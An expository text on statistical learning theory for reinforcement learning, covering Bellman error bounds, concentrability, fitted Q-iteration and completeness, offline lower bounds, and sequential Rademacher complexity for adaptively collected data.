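Language models avoid this problem to the extent that the base model already solves some of the prompts, because training can reinforce those successes. If the base model never produced a correct answer, every reward would be 0, and training with right-or-wrong rewards would have no signal to learn from, even if a good adapter had a very short description.

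## Value-function classes and the Bellman error on fixed data

If the data already cover every leaf, a learner does not have to search for the rewarded one. In offline reinforcement learning, when the recorded transitions are independent draws from one distribution, a learner with a class of value functions can compute a loss for every candidate on every transition, including those whose policies nobody has run. Rademacher complexity therefore carries over better here than in any other setting without a simulator. The remaining difficulty is that this loss differs from the one the learner needs by an amount that varies across candidates.

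### From Bellman error to lost reward

Duan, Jin and Li (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, set out how much of the supervised theory applies to such data. For each step $h$ the learner has $n$ independent transitions $(s,a,r,s')$, with $(s,a)$ from a distribution $\mu_h$. Each reward is at most 1, so values can reach $H$. A candidate $f$ has one function $f_h$ per step. Write $V_{f_h}(s)=\max_a f_h(s,a)$, and let $\pi_f$ be the greedy policy of $f$. The Bellman update turns the function for step $h+1$ into a prediction for step $h$, and the Bellman error measures how far $f$ is from agreeing with its own predictions:

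$$(\mathcal T f_{h+1})(s,a)=\mathbb E\big[r+V_{f_{h+1}}(s')\,\big|\,s,a\big],\qquad \mathcal E(f)=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_{\mu_h}\big[(f_h-\mathcal T f_{h+1})^2\big].$$

Only $Q^\star$ has no Bellman error anywhere, but the data measure the error only where $\mu_h$ puts its weight. Concentrability describes how well the data cover what policies can reach. It is the smallest number $C$ such that

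$$d^\pi_h(s,a)\le C\,\mu_h(s,a)\quad\text{for every policy }\pi\text{, step }h\text{, state }s\text{ and action }a.$$

In the two-room game, the coin-tossing logging policy opens the box in room B with probability 0.2, and the policy "right, then open" does so with probability 0.8. The ratio is 4, and no other state-action pair has a larger one, so $C=4$. If the logging policy goes right only one time in a hundred, $C$ rises to 200.

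With good coverage, a small Bellman error guarantees a good policy:

$$V^\star-V^{\pi_f}\ \le\ 2H\sqrt{C\cdot\mathcal E(f)} .$$

The proof starts from the fact that $\pi_f$ takes the action with the largest $f$-value, so $f$ rates the optimal action no higher. Working forward from the first step then gives

$$V^\star-V^{\pi_f}\le\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E^{\pi^\star}\big[(\mathcal T f_{h+1}-f_h)(s_h,a_h)\big]+\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E^{\pi_f}\big[(f_h-\mathcal T f_{h+1})(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

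The sum under $\pi^\star$ measures how much $f$ underestimates the value of the best policy, and the sum under $\pi_f$ measures how much it overestimates the value of $\pi_f$. Each expectation is at most the root mean square of the error under the same policy. Neither policy visits any pair more than $C$ times as often as the data do, so this root mean square is at most $\sqrt C$ times the one under $\mu_h$. Averaging over the steps gives the lemma. For $H=10$ and $C=4$, guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 out of a possible 10 requires a Bellman error of at most 0.000625, or a root mean square error of 0.025 per step.

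Concentrability restricts the environment as well as the data. In the binary tree of depth 20, each of the million leaves has a policy that reaches it with certainty, and any data distribution gives at least one leaf a probability of a millionth or less. So $C$ is at least a million for any data set. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, used such trees to prove that the learner's sample size must grow exponentially with the horizon even if it chooses the data distribution itself. They also found that good coverage is possible in a common kind of environment, where an agent moves among a few hidden positions and sees a random camera image of each. Some mixture of policies then produces data with $C$ equal to the number of positions times the number of actions, however many images there are.

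### The double-sampling bias

The learner cannot compute $\mathcal E(f)$, because $\mathcal T f_{h+1}$ is an average over next states and each transition contains only one. The natural substitute is the squared temporal-difference loss, which uses the next state that occurred:

$$\big(f_h(s,a)-y\big)^2,\qquad y=r+V_{f_{h+1}}(s').$$

Given $s$ and $a$, the average of $y$ is $(\mathcal T f_{h+1})(s,a)$. Adding and subtracting this average inside the square leaves a cross term that averages to zero, so for a deterministic reward

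$$\mathbb E\big[(f_h(s,a)-y)^2\,\big|\,s,a\big]=\big(f_h(s,a)-(\mathcal T f_{h+1})(s,a)\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}\big(V_{f_{h+1}}(s')\,\big|\,s,a\big).$$

Noisy labels also add a variance term to the loss in supervised regression, but that term is the same for every hypothesis, so it cancels when the learner compares two of them. Here the variance depends on $f$, because the target is computed partly from $f$. The loss therefore favours candidates that assign similar values to all the possible next states, whether or not those values are right.

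Suppose a learner can take a sure reward of 0.4 or gamble. The gamble leads to a winning room or a losing room with equal probability, and at the second step the winning room gives a reward of 1 and the losing room gives 0. The class contains the correct function $f$ and a wrong function $g$. Neither function incurs any loss on the sure reward.

| | $f$ | $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the gamble | 0.5 | 0.3 |
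| Value of the sure payment | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Values of the winning and losing rooms | 1 and 0 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| Temporal-difference loss of the gamble | 0.25 | 0.1025 |
| Temporal-difference loss in the rooms | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Total temporal-difference loss | 0.25 | 0.165 |
| Variance included in that total | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Total squared Bellman error | 0 | 0.1025 |

A learner that minimizes the temporal-difference loss picks $g$ and takes the sure payment, which is worth less than the gamble. More data make this choice more likely, since the numbers in the table are exact averages. If the gamble always led to the same room, the variance would be zero and the learner would choose correctly.

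### Two next states for each transition

A learner with two independent next states $s'$ and $\tilde s'$ for the same state and action can estimate the variance and subtract it:

$$\big(f_h(s,a)-r-V_{f_{h+1}}(s')\big)^2-\tfrac12\big(V_{f_{h+1}}(s')-V_{f_{h+1}}(\tilde s')\big)^2 .$$

In the gamble, the two rooms differ half of the time. For $f$, the correction averages $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\cdot1=0.25$, which removes the whole bias. For $g$, it averages 0.0625, and subtracting it leaves the Bellman error of $g$.

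The corrected loss is an ordinary function of an ordinary example, now with five entries. Symmetrization applies. Let $\mathcal E_{\min}$ be the smallest Bellman error of any function in the class, and $\hat f$ the function with the smallest average corrected loss. Duan and colleagues show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathcal E(\hat f)-\mathcal E_{\min}\ \le\ c\sum_{h=1}^H\Big(\mathfrak R_n(V_{\mathcal F_{h+1}})+\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F_h)\Big)+cH^2\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

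where $c$ is a constant and $V_{\mathcal F_{h+1}}$ is the class of functions $V_{f_{h+1}}$. The step from the loss to the class uses the fact that the corrected loss changes by at most a multiple of $H$ times any change in $f_h(s,a)$, $V_{f_{h+1}}(s')$ or $V_{f_{h+1}}(\tilde s')$. Taking the maximum over $A$ actions raises the complexity by a factor of at most $\sqrt2A$.

This is the closest analogue of the supervised bound in this setting. It holds for any environment, even if the class does not contain $Q^\star$, and coverage matters only for converting the Bellman error into lost reward. However, it compares against the smallest Bellman error in the class, and a class may contain a function whose greedy policy is excellent but no function with a small Bellman error. For example, $2Q^\star$ has the same greedy policy as $Q^\star$, but its Bellman error at each state and action equals the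 reward there.

The main obstacle is getting a second sample of the next state, which requires a simulator or a system that can return to its previous state. The method therefore does not work for most recorded data.

### Two functions and one next state

With a single next state per transition, Duan and colleagues prove that no algorithm has a comparable guarantee. For every number of states $S$ and every sample size $n$, there is an environment with one action and a class of two functions such that the chosen function satisfies

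$$\mathbb E\big[\mathcal E(\hat f)\big]-\mathcal E_{\min}\ \ge\ \Omega\Big(\min\Big\{1,\frac{\sqrt S}{n}\Big\}\Big),$$

where $\Omega$ hides a constant factor.

In this construction, an episode moves from the start to one of $S$ equally likely middle states and then to one of four end states. Each end state is labeled with two signs, $j$ and $k$. One function, $f^{\text{sign}}$, assigns 1 to an end state if $k$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The other, $f^{\text{match}}$, assigns 1 if $j$ and $k$ are equal and 0 otherwise. Both assign $\tfrac12$ to every middle state.

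There are two kinds of environment. In the first, a fair coin toss for each middle state decides whether a positive $k$ has probability $\tfrac12(1+\varepsilon)$ or $\tfrac12(1-\varepsilon)$. The average of $f^{\text{sign}}$ over next states then differs from $\tfrac12$ by $\varepsilon/2$, while $f^{\text{match}}$ is exactly right at every middle state. In the second, the coin toss instead sets the probability that $j$ and $k$ match, and the two functions swap roles. Choosing the wrong function increases the Bellman error by $\varepsilon^2/12$.

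A single transition from a middle state gives no information about which kind of environment it came from, because the direction of the tilt is random and all four end states are equally likely. The learner gets information only when a middle state repeats. With a million transitions and $10^{16}$ middle states, the chance of any repeat is about 1 in 20,000, so the learner can only guess. By Massart's lemma, the Rademacher complexity of the two functions on a million points is at most 0.0012, and in supervised learning 220 examples are enough to compare two hypotheses to within 0.1. A bound that depended only on the class and the sample size would be the same for ten states as for $10^{16}$, so no such bound can hold here.

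The problem is easy when the data contain two next states per transition. With $\varepsilon=0.4$, the two next states agree on the tilted feature 58 percent of the time and on the other feature 50 percent of the time. A thousand pairs are enough to tell the two features apart, whatever the number of middle states.

The lower bound holds even if the learner knows the data distribution and $C=1$, so poor coverage is not the cause. However, the bound applies only to the Bellman error. The construction has only one action, so every policy is optimal, and neither function in the class is the true value function. It therefore does not show whether a learner could find a good policy when the class contains $Q^\star$.

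### Fitted Q-iteration and Bellman completeness

Fitted Q-iteration avoids the varying variance by fitting one step at a time, starting from the last:

1. Set $\hat f_{H+1}=0$.
2. For $h=H,H-1,\dots,1$, compute the targets $r+V_{\hat f_{h+1}}(s')$ and let $\hat f_h$ be the function in $\mathcal F_h$ with the smallest average squared distance from them.

The targets at each step use a function that is already fixed, so their variance adds the same amount to every candidate's loss and cancels when the losses are compared. In the gamble, the algorithm first fits the values of the rooms as 1 and 0. It then compares 0.5 and 0.3 as values of the gamble. Their losses are 0.25 and 0.29, so it correctly picks 0.5.

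The best prediction of the targets is $\mathcal T\hat f_{h+1}$, and the regression can find it only if it lies in $\mathcal F_h$. The assumption that guarantees this is Bellman completeness: for every $f_{h+1}\in\mathcal F_{h+1}$, the update $\mathcal T f_{h+1}$ belongs to $\mathcal F_h$. If it holds up to a mean squared error of $\epsilon_0$, Duan and colleagues obtain

$$\mathcal E(\hat f)\le\epsilon_0+8\sum_{h=1}^H\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F_h)+4H^2\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2H/\delta)}{n}} .$$

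Rademacher complexity again bounds the error with one next state per transition, but the bound shrinks slowly as the data grows. For functions that are linear in ten features, with ten steps and a million transitions per step, the bound is about 5, while the lemma requires 0.000625 for a useful policy. Duan and colleagues therefore also use local Rademacher complexity, which counts only functions close to the best one. For $d$ linear features, the relevant quantity is then $2d/n$ instead of $H\sqrt{2d/n}$. In the same example, the statistical error falls to about 0.0025 times an unspecified constant. The guaranteed loss of reward then shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ instead of $1/n^{1/4}$, so halving it takes four times as much data instead of sixteen.

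Chen and Jiang had proved the faster rate for finite classes. With a discount factor $\gamma$, a number of transitions on the order of

$$\frac{C\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4}$$

is enough to lose at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the largest possible value. This is the supervised sample size multiplied by the coverage and a power of the effective horizon. Kausthubh and Bharadwaj (2025), in *Generalisation in Multi-Task Offline Q-Learning*, analysed an existing version of fitted Q-iteration for $T$ tasks whose value functions share a set of learned features. For a single step, the error from learning the shared features shrinks with the total number of transitions $nT$, and the error from each task's own weights shrinks only with $n$. Their bound for the whole horizon contains the size of the class where the other bounds have its logarithm, which makes it far too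 large for any rich class.

### A helper class for the variance

The variance is also the smallest error that any function of $s$ and $a$ can achieve in predicting the target $y$. A learner can therefore estimate it by regression, using a second class $\mathcal G$ that contains $\mathcal T f_{h+1}$ for every candidate $f$. The minimax estimator picks the $f\in\mathcal F$ that minimizes

$$\max_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \frac1{nH}\sum_{(s,a,r,s',h)}\Big[\big(f_h(s,a)-y\big)^2-\big(g_h(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big],\qquad y=r+V_{f_{h+1}}(s').$$

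In the gamble, the helper class needs a function with value 0.5 for the gamble and values 1 and 0 for the rooms. The score of $f$ is then $0.25-0.25=0$, and the score of $g$ is $0.165-0.0625=0.1025$, its exact Bellman error. Duan and colleagues bound the excess Bellman error by the Rademacher complexities of $\mathcal F$, $\mathcal G$ and $V_{\mathcal F}$, plus an error term for how far $\mathcal G$ is from containing all the updates.

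A learner with a class $\mathcal M$ of environment models can build the helper class from those models. Chen and Jiang put the optimal value function of every model into $\mathcal F$, and the Bellman update of each of these functions under every model into $\mathcal G$. Then $\log|\mathcal G|\le2\log|\mathcal M|$, and the learner needs no assumption on $\mathcal M$ beyond realizability. However, $\log|\mathcal M|$ can be very large even when the models have few distinct value functions.

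### Why completeness is a troublesome assumption

Adding a function to a class can destroy completeness, though never realizability. In the gamble, the step-1 values 0.5 and 0.3 and the room values of $f$ and $g$ form a complete class, because both pairs of room values average to 0.5. Now add a function that gives the winning room 1 and the losing room 0.6. Its update gives the gamble a value of 0.8, which no step-1 function has. Restoring completeness requires adding a step-1 function with that value. In a longer problem, the update of that function may require another function one step earlier, and so on back to the start. Duan and colleagues note that the class may become exceedingly large in this way. With a helper class $\mathcal G$, the additions stop after one step, because only $\mathcal G$ has to contain the new update.

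In supervised learning, a larger network has a smaller approximation error and at worst needs more data. When a guarantee depends on completeness, a larger network may lose it altogether, which *An Incomplete Theory for RL* describes as seriously at odds with practice. The essay also points out that completeness depends on both the class and the environment, so nobody can check it from the class alone.

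Chen and Jiang show how demanding completeness is for classes that group states and give all states in a group the same values. Such a class contains $Q^\star$ if the states in each group have equal optimal values. It is complete only if, for each action, they also have equal rewards and equal probabilities of moving to every other group, a condition called bisimulation. Grouping a state that leads to a sure 0.5 with one that leads to the gamble preserves realizability, since both have an optimal value of 0.5. But it breaks completeness, because a function that overvalues the losing room raises the update only for the state that leads to the gamble.

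Whether an online learner needs completeness is a separate open question.

### Good coverage and the right function are not enough

Every analysis of offline learning that relied on concentrability also assumed something stronger than realizability. Chen and Jiang conjectured that a stronger assumption was necessary, and explained why the usual ways of proving this could not work. A typical lower bound uses a family of exponentially many environments, but the learner could treat that family as a model class, and the logarithm of its size would be small enough for efficient learning. Another approach hides which state the learner is in and shows it only the values that the class assigns to that state. If the environment has few states, the learner can still succeed by merging states with identical values. A proof therefore needed very many states and a vast number of environments that share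 a handful of value functions.

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) found such a family and proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. At the start, one action leads to a state W with a known reward, and the other leads to a random state in a hidden "planted" subset of the middle states. Later actions have no effect. A planted state leads to X (reward 1) with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise to Y (reward 0). An unplanted state leads to Z (reward $\alpha/\beta$) with probability $\beta$ and otherwise to Y. All middle states therefore have the same value, so the planted states can't be identified from the value function.

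The environments come in two types:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of middle states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| $\alpha$, chance that a planted state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| $\beta$, chance that an unplanted state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward in W, before discounting | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Better first action | to W | to the planted states |
| Share of all middle states leading to X, Y, Z | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 |

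The data contain transitions from the start, from all middle states equally, and from W, X and Y. They omit Z, whose reward would immediately reveal the type. The definition of concentrability allows this because no policy can reach Z, and the coefficient $C$ is at most 16. Transitions from the start show some planted states, and transitions from the middle states show where those states lead, but the learner can connect the two only if the same state appears in both. Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm with fewer than about $S^{1/3}$ samples loses a constant fraction of the possible reward on some environment in the family. For $10^{12}$ states, that is on the order of 10,000 samples, and the number grows without limit as $S$ does, even though the class has only two functions.

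The class even contains the value function of every policy, but it is not complete. In a type 1 environment, the Bellman update of the type 2 function is proportional to 1/4 at planted states and 3/4 at unplanted ones. A helper class containing these updates would need a separate function for every possible planted subset, so the logarithm of its size would be on the order of $S$.

Surprisingly, the difficulty comes from data that cover too much. If the data included only reachable states, every recorded middle state would be planted, and the share leading to X would be $\alpha$. Foster and colleagues call this over-coverage. They also prove a version in which the data come from a mixture of policies, so that every recorded state is reachable. The sample size must then be at least on the order of

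$$\min\Big\{\frac{S^{1/3}}{(\log S)^2},\ 2^{C/32},\ 2^{1/(1-\gamma)}\Big\}.$$

This is a weaker result for moderate $C$, since $2^{C/32}$ is only 4 at $C=64$ and reaches a million at $C=640$.

The hard environments must have random transitions, because with deterministic transitions the double-sampling bias vanishes and minimizing the temporal-difference loss succeeds under realizability and concentrability. Foster and colleagues also discuss a condition from Xie and Jiang (2021) that makes realizability sufficient. It requires the data to cover every possible successor of every state, including the successors of unreachable states. The family above violates this condition at Z.

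### Complete trajectories

Foster and colleagues assume independent transitions. A data set of whole episodes would solve their first construction, because episodes that begin with the second action show directly how often planted states lead to X. This advantage holds generally for linear value functions. Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári proved in 2024 that complete trajectories are enough if the data cover all policies and every policy's value function is linear in known features. Che's *A Tutorial* (2025) tabulates the known combinations of assumptions and lists the same assumptions without trajectories as intractable, because of Foster and colleagues' result.

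Zheng (2026), in *Computationally Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with All-Policy Linear Realizability*, gives an algorithm for this setting that also runs in polynomial time. It works backwards from the last step with one regression per step, like fitted Q-iteration, but builds its targets from recorded rewards:

- At a later state where the fitted values of the actions differ by at least twice the margin of error, it cuts the episode and substitutes the highest fitted value minus that margin.
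- At all other later states it continues along the recorded episode.

The substituted number always lies between the true values of the worst and the best action, so some random mixture of those two actions has exactly that value. The average target is therefore the true value of a real policy. That value lies in the linear class by assumption, so completeness is not needed. The number of episodes needed grows polynomially with the horizon, the number of features and $C$, and like $1/\varepsilon^2$ up to logarithmic factors. The constants are far from practical. With ten steps, ten features, weight vectors of length at most 10, $C=16$ and 95 percent confidence, Zheng's explicit formula gives about $10^{20}$ episodes to come within 1 of the best total reward on a scale of 10.

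Trajectory data helps less under weaker assumptions. Che also lists a negative result by Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) for trajectory data when realizability and coverage hold for only a single policy.

### Data that cover only a good policy

Requiring the data to cover every policy is a strong assumption. In Che's example of Go, almost every position is reachable under some policy, so $C$ grows with the number of positions even if the data are uniform. Partial coverage is a more realistic condition that requires only that the data cover the optimal policy. Under this condition, the lemma that turns Bellman error into lost reward no longer gives a useful guarantee, because its second sum concerns the learner's own policy, which may reach states and actions that the data don't cover. Algorithms for this setting are usually pessimistic, meaning they favor policies that do well in all the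 environments compatible with the data.

*On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) proves that partial coverage is not enough even with completeness. In its construction, two first actions, $u$ and $v$, give a reward of 1 with probabilities $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12+\Delta$, in an order unknown to the learner. The action with the higher probability leads through a large group of intermediate states to room B, and the other leads through a second large group to room A. Both rooms have an optimal value of 1. In room B the optimal action is $z$, which appears in the data. In room A it is $x$ or $y$, but the data there contain only $z$.

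A safe learner therefore has to find out which first action leads to room B. It can compare the rewards of $u$ and $v$, which takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ samples. Or it can wait until an intermediate state that followed $u$ or $v$ in one transition turns up as the starting point of another, which takes on the order of $\sqrt S$. The lower bound is

$$n\ \ge\ \Omega\Big(\frac1\varepsilon\min\Big\{\sqrt S,\ \frac1{\Delta^2}\Big\}\Big),$$

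although the class has only four functions, satisfies completeness and contains $Q^\star$. A version for complete trajectories adds $2^H$ to the minimum and loses a factor polynomial in $H$, so trajectories do not remove the difficulty either.

The learner's trouble in this example is deciding what to do, since it can narrow down $Q^\star$ well and still not know which action is safe. Liu and colleagues separate the two problems. Let $\mathcal F_{\text{conf}}$ be the set of value functions still compatible with the data. Their algorithm chooses a distribution over policies whose expected loss satisfies

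$$\text{loss}\ \le\ \mathrm{Dec}_\lambda(\mathcal F_{\text{conf}})+\lambda\max_{f\in\mathcal F_{\text{conf}}}D^{\pi^\star}(f\,\|\,M^\star).$$

The last term, the estimation error, is the largest discrepancy $D$ between a remaining function and the true environment $M^\star$ along the optimal policy. The decision complexity $\mathrm{Dec}_\lambda$ is the smallest worst-case loss over environments whose $Q^\star$ lies in $\mathcal F_{\text{conf}}$, after subtracting $\lambda$ times each environment's own discrepancy with the set. Completeness helps control only the estimation error.

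Liu and colleagues give three conditions that control the decision complexity: a clear gap between the values of the best and second-best actions (a large $\Delta$ in the example), a penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference policy, and a curvature condition suited to continuous actions. Each works with any of three conditions for the estimation error: Bellman completeness, a second class that represents how policies' visits compare with the data, or a low-rank structure together with specially collected data. Earlier work had covered two of the nine combinations. For the penalized problem, the new analysis reduces the required sample size from order $1/\varepsilon^4$ to $1/\varepsilon^2$. They also give the first guarantee with general function classes for Conservative Q-Learning, a widely used pessimistic algorithm.

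## Sequential Rademacher complexity for data that depend on earlier choices

A learner's earlier choices can affect its later data in prediction as well as in reinforcement learning. *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* (Sridharan, 2012) gives the example of a spam filter. Spammers adapt to the filter, so its past decisions influence the emails it receives later.

Symmetrization fails when data depend on earlier choices, because swapping an early example with its ghost copy can change the later ones. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2026) gives a simple example in which each prediction determines the distribution of later labels. *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities* (Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari, 2010) studies a version of Rademacher complexity that still works under this kind of dependence.

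### A tree in place of a sample

Suppose the distribution of the point $z_t$ in round $t$ depends on the earlier points, and let $z'_t$ be a ghost point drawn from the same distribution. Given the past, the two points are interchangeable, but the one that enters the history affects the distribution of every later point. The symmetrization proof therefore uses the random sign $\sigma_t$ to select which one enters, so each later point becomes a function of the signs before it.

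These functions form a binary tree $\mathbf z$ of depth $n$. The root holds the first point, and each sign sends the path left or right to the next one. The ordinary complexity on a fixed sample and the sequential complexity on a tree are

$$\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\sigma_t f(z_t)\Big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\sigma_t f\big(\mathbf z_t(\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_{t-1})\big)\Big].$$

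The sequential Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak R^{\text{seq}}_n(\mathcal F)$ is the value for the worst tree. Block, Dagan and Rakhlin (2021) point out in *Majorizing Measures, Sequential Complexities, and Online Learning* that the formulas for a tree and for a fixed sample agree when all the nodes at each level of the tree hold the same point. The worst tree therefore gives at least as large a value as any fixed sample.

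For a finite class, the sequential complexity satisfies the same bound as in Massart's lemma, $\sqrt{2\log|\mathcal F|/n}$. A class of $2^{20}$ hypotheses therefore has a sequential complexity of at most 0.18 after 878 rounds, however the data depend on the past. The sequential and classical complexities can differ much more for infinite classes, even very simple ones.

### Thresholds

Thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1 have VC dimension 1. On three fixed points, say 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, they produce only four of the eight possible labellings. Now let a plus sign stand for "yes", meaning that the point lies below the cut-off, and build a tree by repeated halving:

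- The root is 1/2.
- After a plus, the next point is 3/4. After a minus, it is 1/4.
- The third point is 7/8 after two pluses, 5/8 after plus and minus, 3/8 after minus and plus, and 1/8 after two minuses.

On the path plus, minus, plus, the cut-off must lie above 1/2, below 3/4 and above 5/8, so a cut-off of 0.7 matches all three signs. Each of the eight paths leaves an interval of length 1/8 for the cut-off, so every path has a threshold that matches it. The same is true at any depth, because the intervals can always be halved again.

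A class shatters a tree if, for every path, it contains a function whose labels match all the signs along that path. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest tree the class shatters. It is infinite for thresholds. It is at least the VC dimension, because a shattered set of points becomes a shattered tree when every node at a level holds the same point. For a finite class it is at most $\log_2|\mathcal F|$, since any two paths require different functions.

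With labels coded as 1 and 0, the best threshold on the halving tree outputs 1 at every point with a plus sign and 0 at every point with a minus sign. Half the signs are plus on average, so the sequential complexity is 0.5 for every $n$. On 1,000 fixed points, the ordinary complexity of thresholds is about 0.025.

If a learner sees 1,000 independent examples labelled by a threshold and picks any threshold that fits them, it mislabels on average at most about 0.2 percent of new points. If an adversary instead chooses the points by halving and tosses a coin for each label, any learner gets about 500 of 1,000 predictions wrong, although some threshold fits all 1,000 labels.

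The example depends on the jump at the cut-off. Rakhlin and colleagues show that the class becomes learnable if each function falls from 1 to 0 along a ramp of slope $L$. With $L=100$, two ramps whose values differ by 0.1 at some point must start at least 0.001 apart. At most 1,001 ramps can all differ from each other by that much, so an adversary can force errors of that size only along a tree of depth at most 9.

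### What a small sequential complexity guarantees

The main guarantee is a uniform law for dependent data. For any distribution over sequences $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$, however each point depends on the earlier ones,

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\big(\mathbb E[f(Z_t)\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_{t-1}]-f(Z_t)\big)\Big]\ \le\ 2\,\mathfrak R^{\text{seq}}_n(\mathcal F).$$

Each term is the difference between an observed value and its expectation given the past, so the term's own expected value given the past is zero. A running sum of such terms is called a martingale. Rakhlin and colleagues give a matching lower bound for the worst distribution, so the left side goes to zero for every distribution as $n$ grows if and only if the sequential complexity does.

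The box that a learner opens again only if it paid the first time shows why this is the right comparison. Its average payout per opening is biased, with an expected value of 0.375 instead of 0.5. But the total payout minus 0.5 for each opening is $-0.5$ with probability one half, and 0 or 1 with probability one quarter each, so its expected value is zero.

The second guarantee concerns online prediction with full feedback. In each round an adversary shows an input, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary reveals the true label. The learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the best fixed hypothesis in hindsight. With absolute loss, the best achievable average regret lies between $\mathfrak R^{\text{seq}}_n(\mathcal F)$ and twice that. A class is online learnable (average regret can go to zero against any adversary) exactly when its sequential complexity goes to zero. For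 yes/no functions, this happens exactly when the Littlestone dimension $d$ is finite.

Earlier work had placed the optimal total regret between $\sqrt{dn}$ and $\sqrt{dn\log n}$. Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification*, proved that it is $\sqrt{dn}$ up to a constant factor. They also studied sampling that changes the population being sampled, as when a navigation app estimates traffic and its directions then change the traffic. Even then, a random sample of order $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ estimates the frequencies of all the sets in a family to within $\varepsilon$. This is the supervised formula, except that $d$ is the Littlestone dimension instead of the VC dimension.

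These results mostly show that a good learner exists but don't provide a practical one. *On Learnability under General Stochastic Processes* (2020) notes that empirical risk minimization fails online for some learnable classes, and that the known general methods are complicated. The bounds can also be very large. With a million rounds and weights scaled to 1, each additional layer multiplies Rakhlin and colleagues' bound on the sequential complexity of neural networks by about 14,000.

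### Data between independent and adversarial

The worst tree is a pessimistic model of an environment that reacts to the learner but is not adversarial. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2018), in *Online Learning*, therefore defined a distribution-dependent version. For a given distribution over sequences, it fills the tree by drawing each pair of points, one real and one ghost, from the conditional distribution given the history that the signs have selected. The complexity is the average over these random trees.

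If the data are independent draws from one distribution, the points along any path form an ordinary sample, so the average over trees and signs equals the ordinary Rademacher complexity. For any other distribution, the average is at most the worst-case sequential complexity.

Rakhlin and colleagues also use this version to prove that half-spaces, which have infinite Littlestone dimension, become online learnable if a small amount of noise shifts each of the adversary's points. The threshold tree suggests why. If the noise spreads each point over a width of 0.001, halving stops working after about ten rounds, because the adversary can no longer reliably place a point inside the remaining interval. Rakhlin and colleagues also find that the difficulty depends on how the inputs arise, even if an adversary picks the labels. *Oracle-efficient Hybrid Learning with Constrained Adversaries* (2026)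 draws on this version of the definition.

### What carries over to reinforcement learning

Sequential Rademacher complexity can handle dependence on past data in reinforcement learning. Haußmann, Çelikok and Kandemir (2026), in *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data*, analyse fitted Q-iteration when the learner collects a fresh batch of $n$ transitions in each round with a policy that may depend on the whole history. Given the history at the start of a round, the value function in the regression target is fixed, so the round is an ordinary regression except that transitions within the batch may depend on each other. The sequential complexity bounds the resulting error.

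For linear classes, with rewards of at most 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and functions bounded by 10, this error in the Bellman update is at most $40/n^{1/4}$, apart from approximation and optimization errors. With a million transitions per round, the bound is about 1.3, while values can reach 10. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many transitions. A sharper argument that approximates the class by a finite one gives a rate close to $1/\sqrt n$ for classes that are not too rich.

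The analysis requires that each transition be used in only one regression, but many practical algorithms store old transitions and reuse them. The current value function then depends on the outcomes in the data, so the recorded target no longer has the right average.

The supervised theory still fails in other ways, most basically because it does not account for the need to explore. The martingale law compares observed rewards with their expectations under the policies that the learner ran, so it gives no guarantee for a policy that visits other states. Haußmann and colleagues have to assume separately that the data cover all states and actions, for example through restarts in a simulator. Covering continuous actions takes a lot of data, because ordinary exploration noise almost never hits the exact action that a greedy policy takes. If the errors vary smoothly with the action (a Lipschitz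 condition), the guaranteed loss falls like $N^{-1/(d_A+2)}$ for $N$ transitions and $d_A$ action dimensions, up to logarithmic factors, and no learner can improve the exponent. For a robot arm with six joints, halving the guaranteed loss takes about 256 times as much data.

Unseen rewards are another difficulty, since the law requires the value of every hypothesis on every data point. In the tree with one rewarded leaf, the open-loop policies have Littlestone dimension 20, so they are easy to learn online. If the learner saw the correct direction after every step, it could find the path in one episode. With only the final reward, it has to try the leaves one by one. For bandits, Futami and Fujisawa have to reweight the observed rewards, as the importance-sampling estimator does.

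The tree in sequential Rademacher complexity also does not help when the regression target depends on the hypothesis, because Duan and colleagues' lower bound for two candidate value functions holds even with independent data.

Sequential complexity is therefore most useful for the regression step inside a larger algorithm. In a contextual bandit, the learner can predict the reward of the action it is about to take and then observe that reward. If the context and action together count as the input, this is online prediction with full feedback. An algorithm with low regret on this task is called an online regression oracle, and a separate rule must choose which actions to try. Block and colleagues list contextual bandits among the uses of sequential complexities.

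### Paying for policy drift

Another approach keeps the ordinary Rademacher complexity and adds a term for the change in the policy during training. Qian, Storkey and He (2026) use this approach in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* to bound how much further an agent's actions fall short of the best available ones in deployment than they appeared to in training. Their analysis of adaptive data assumes that the environment is the same in training and deployment.

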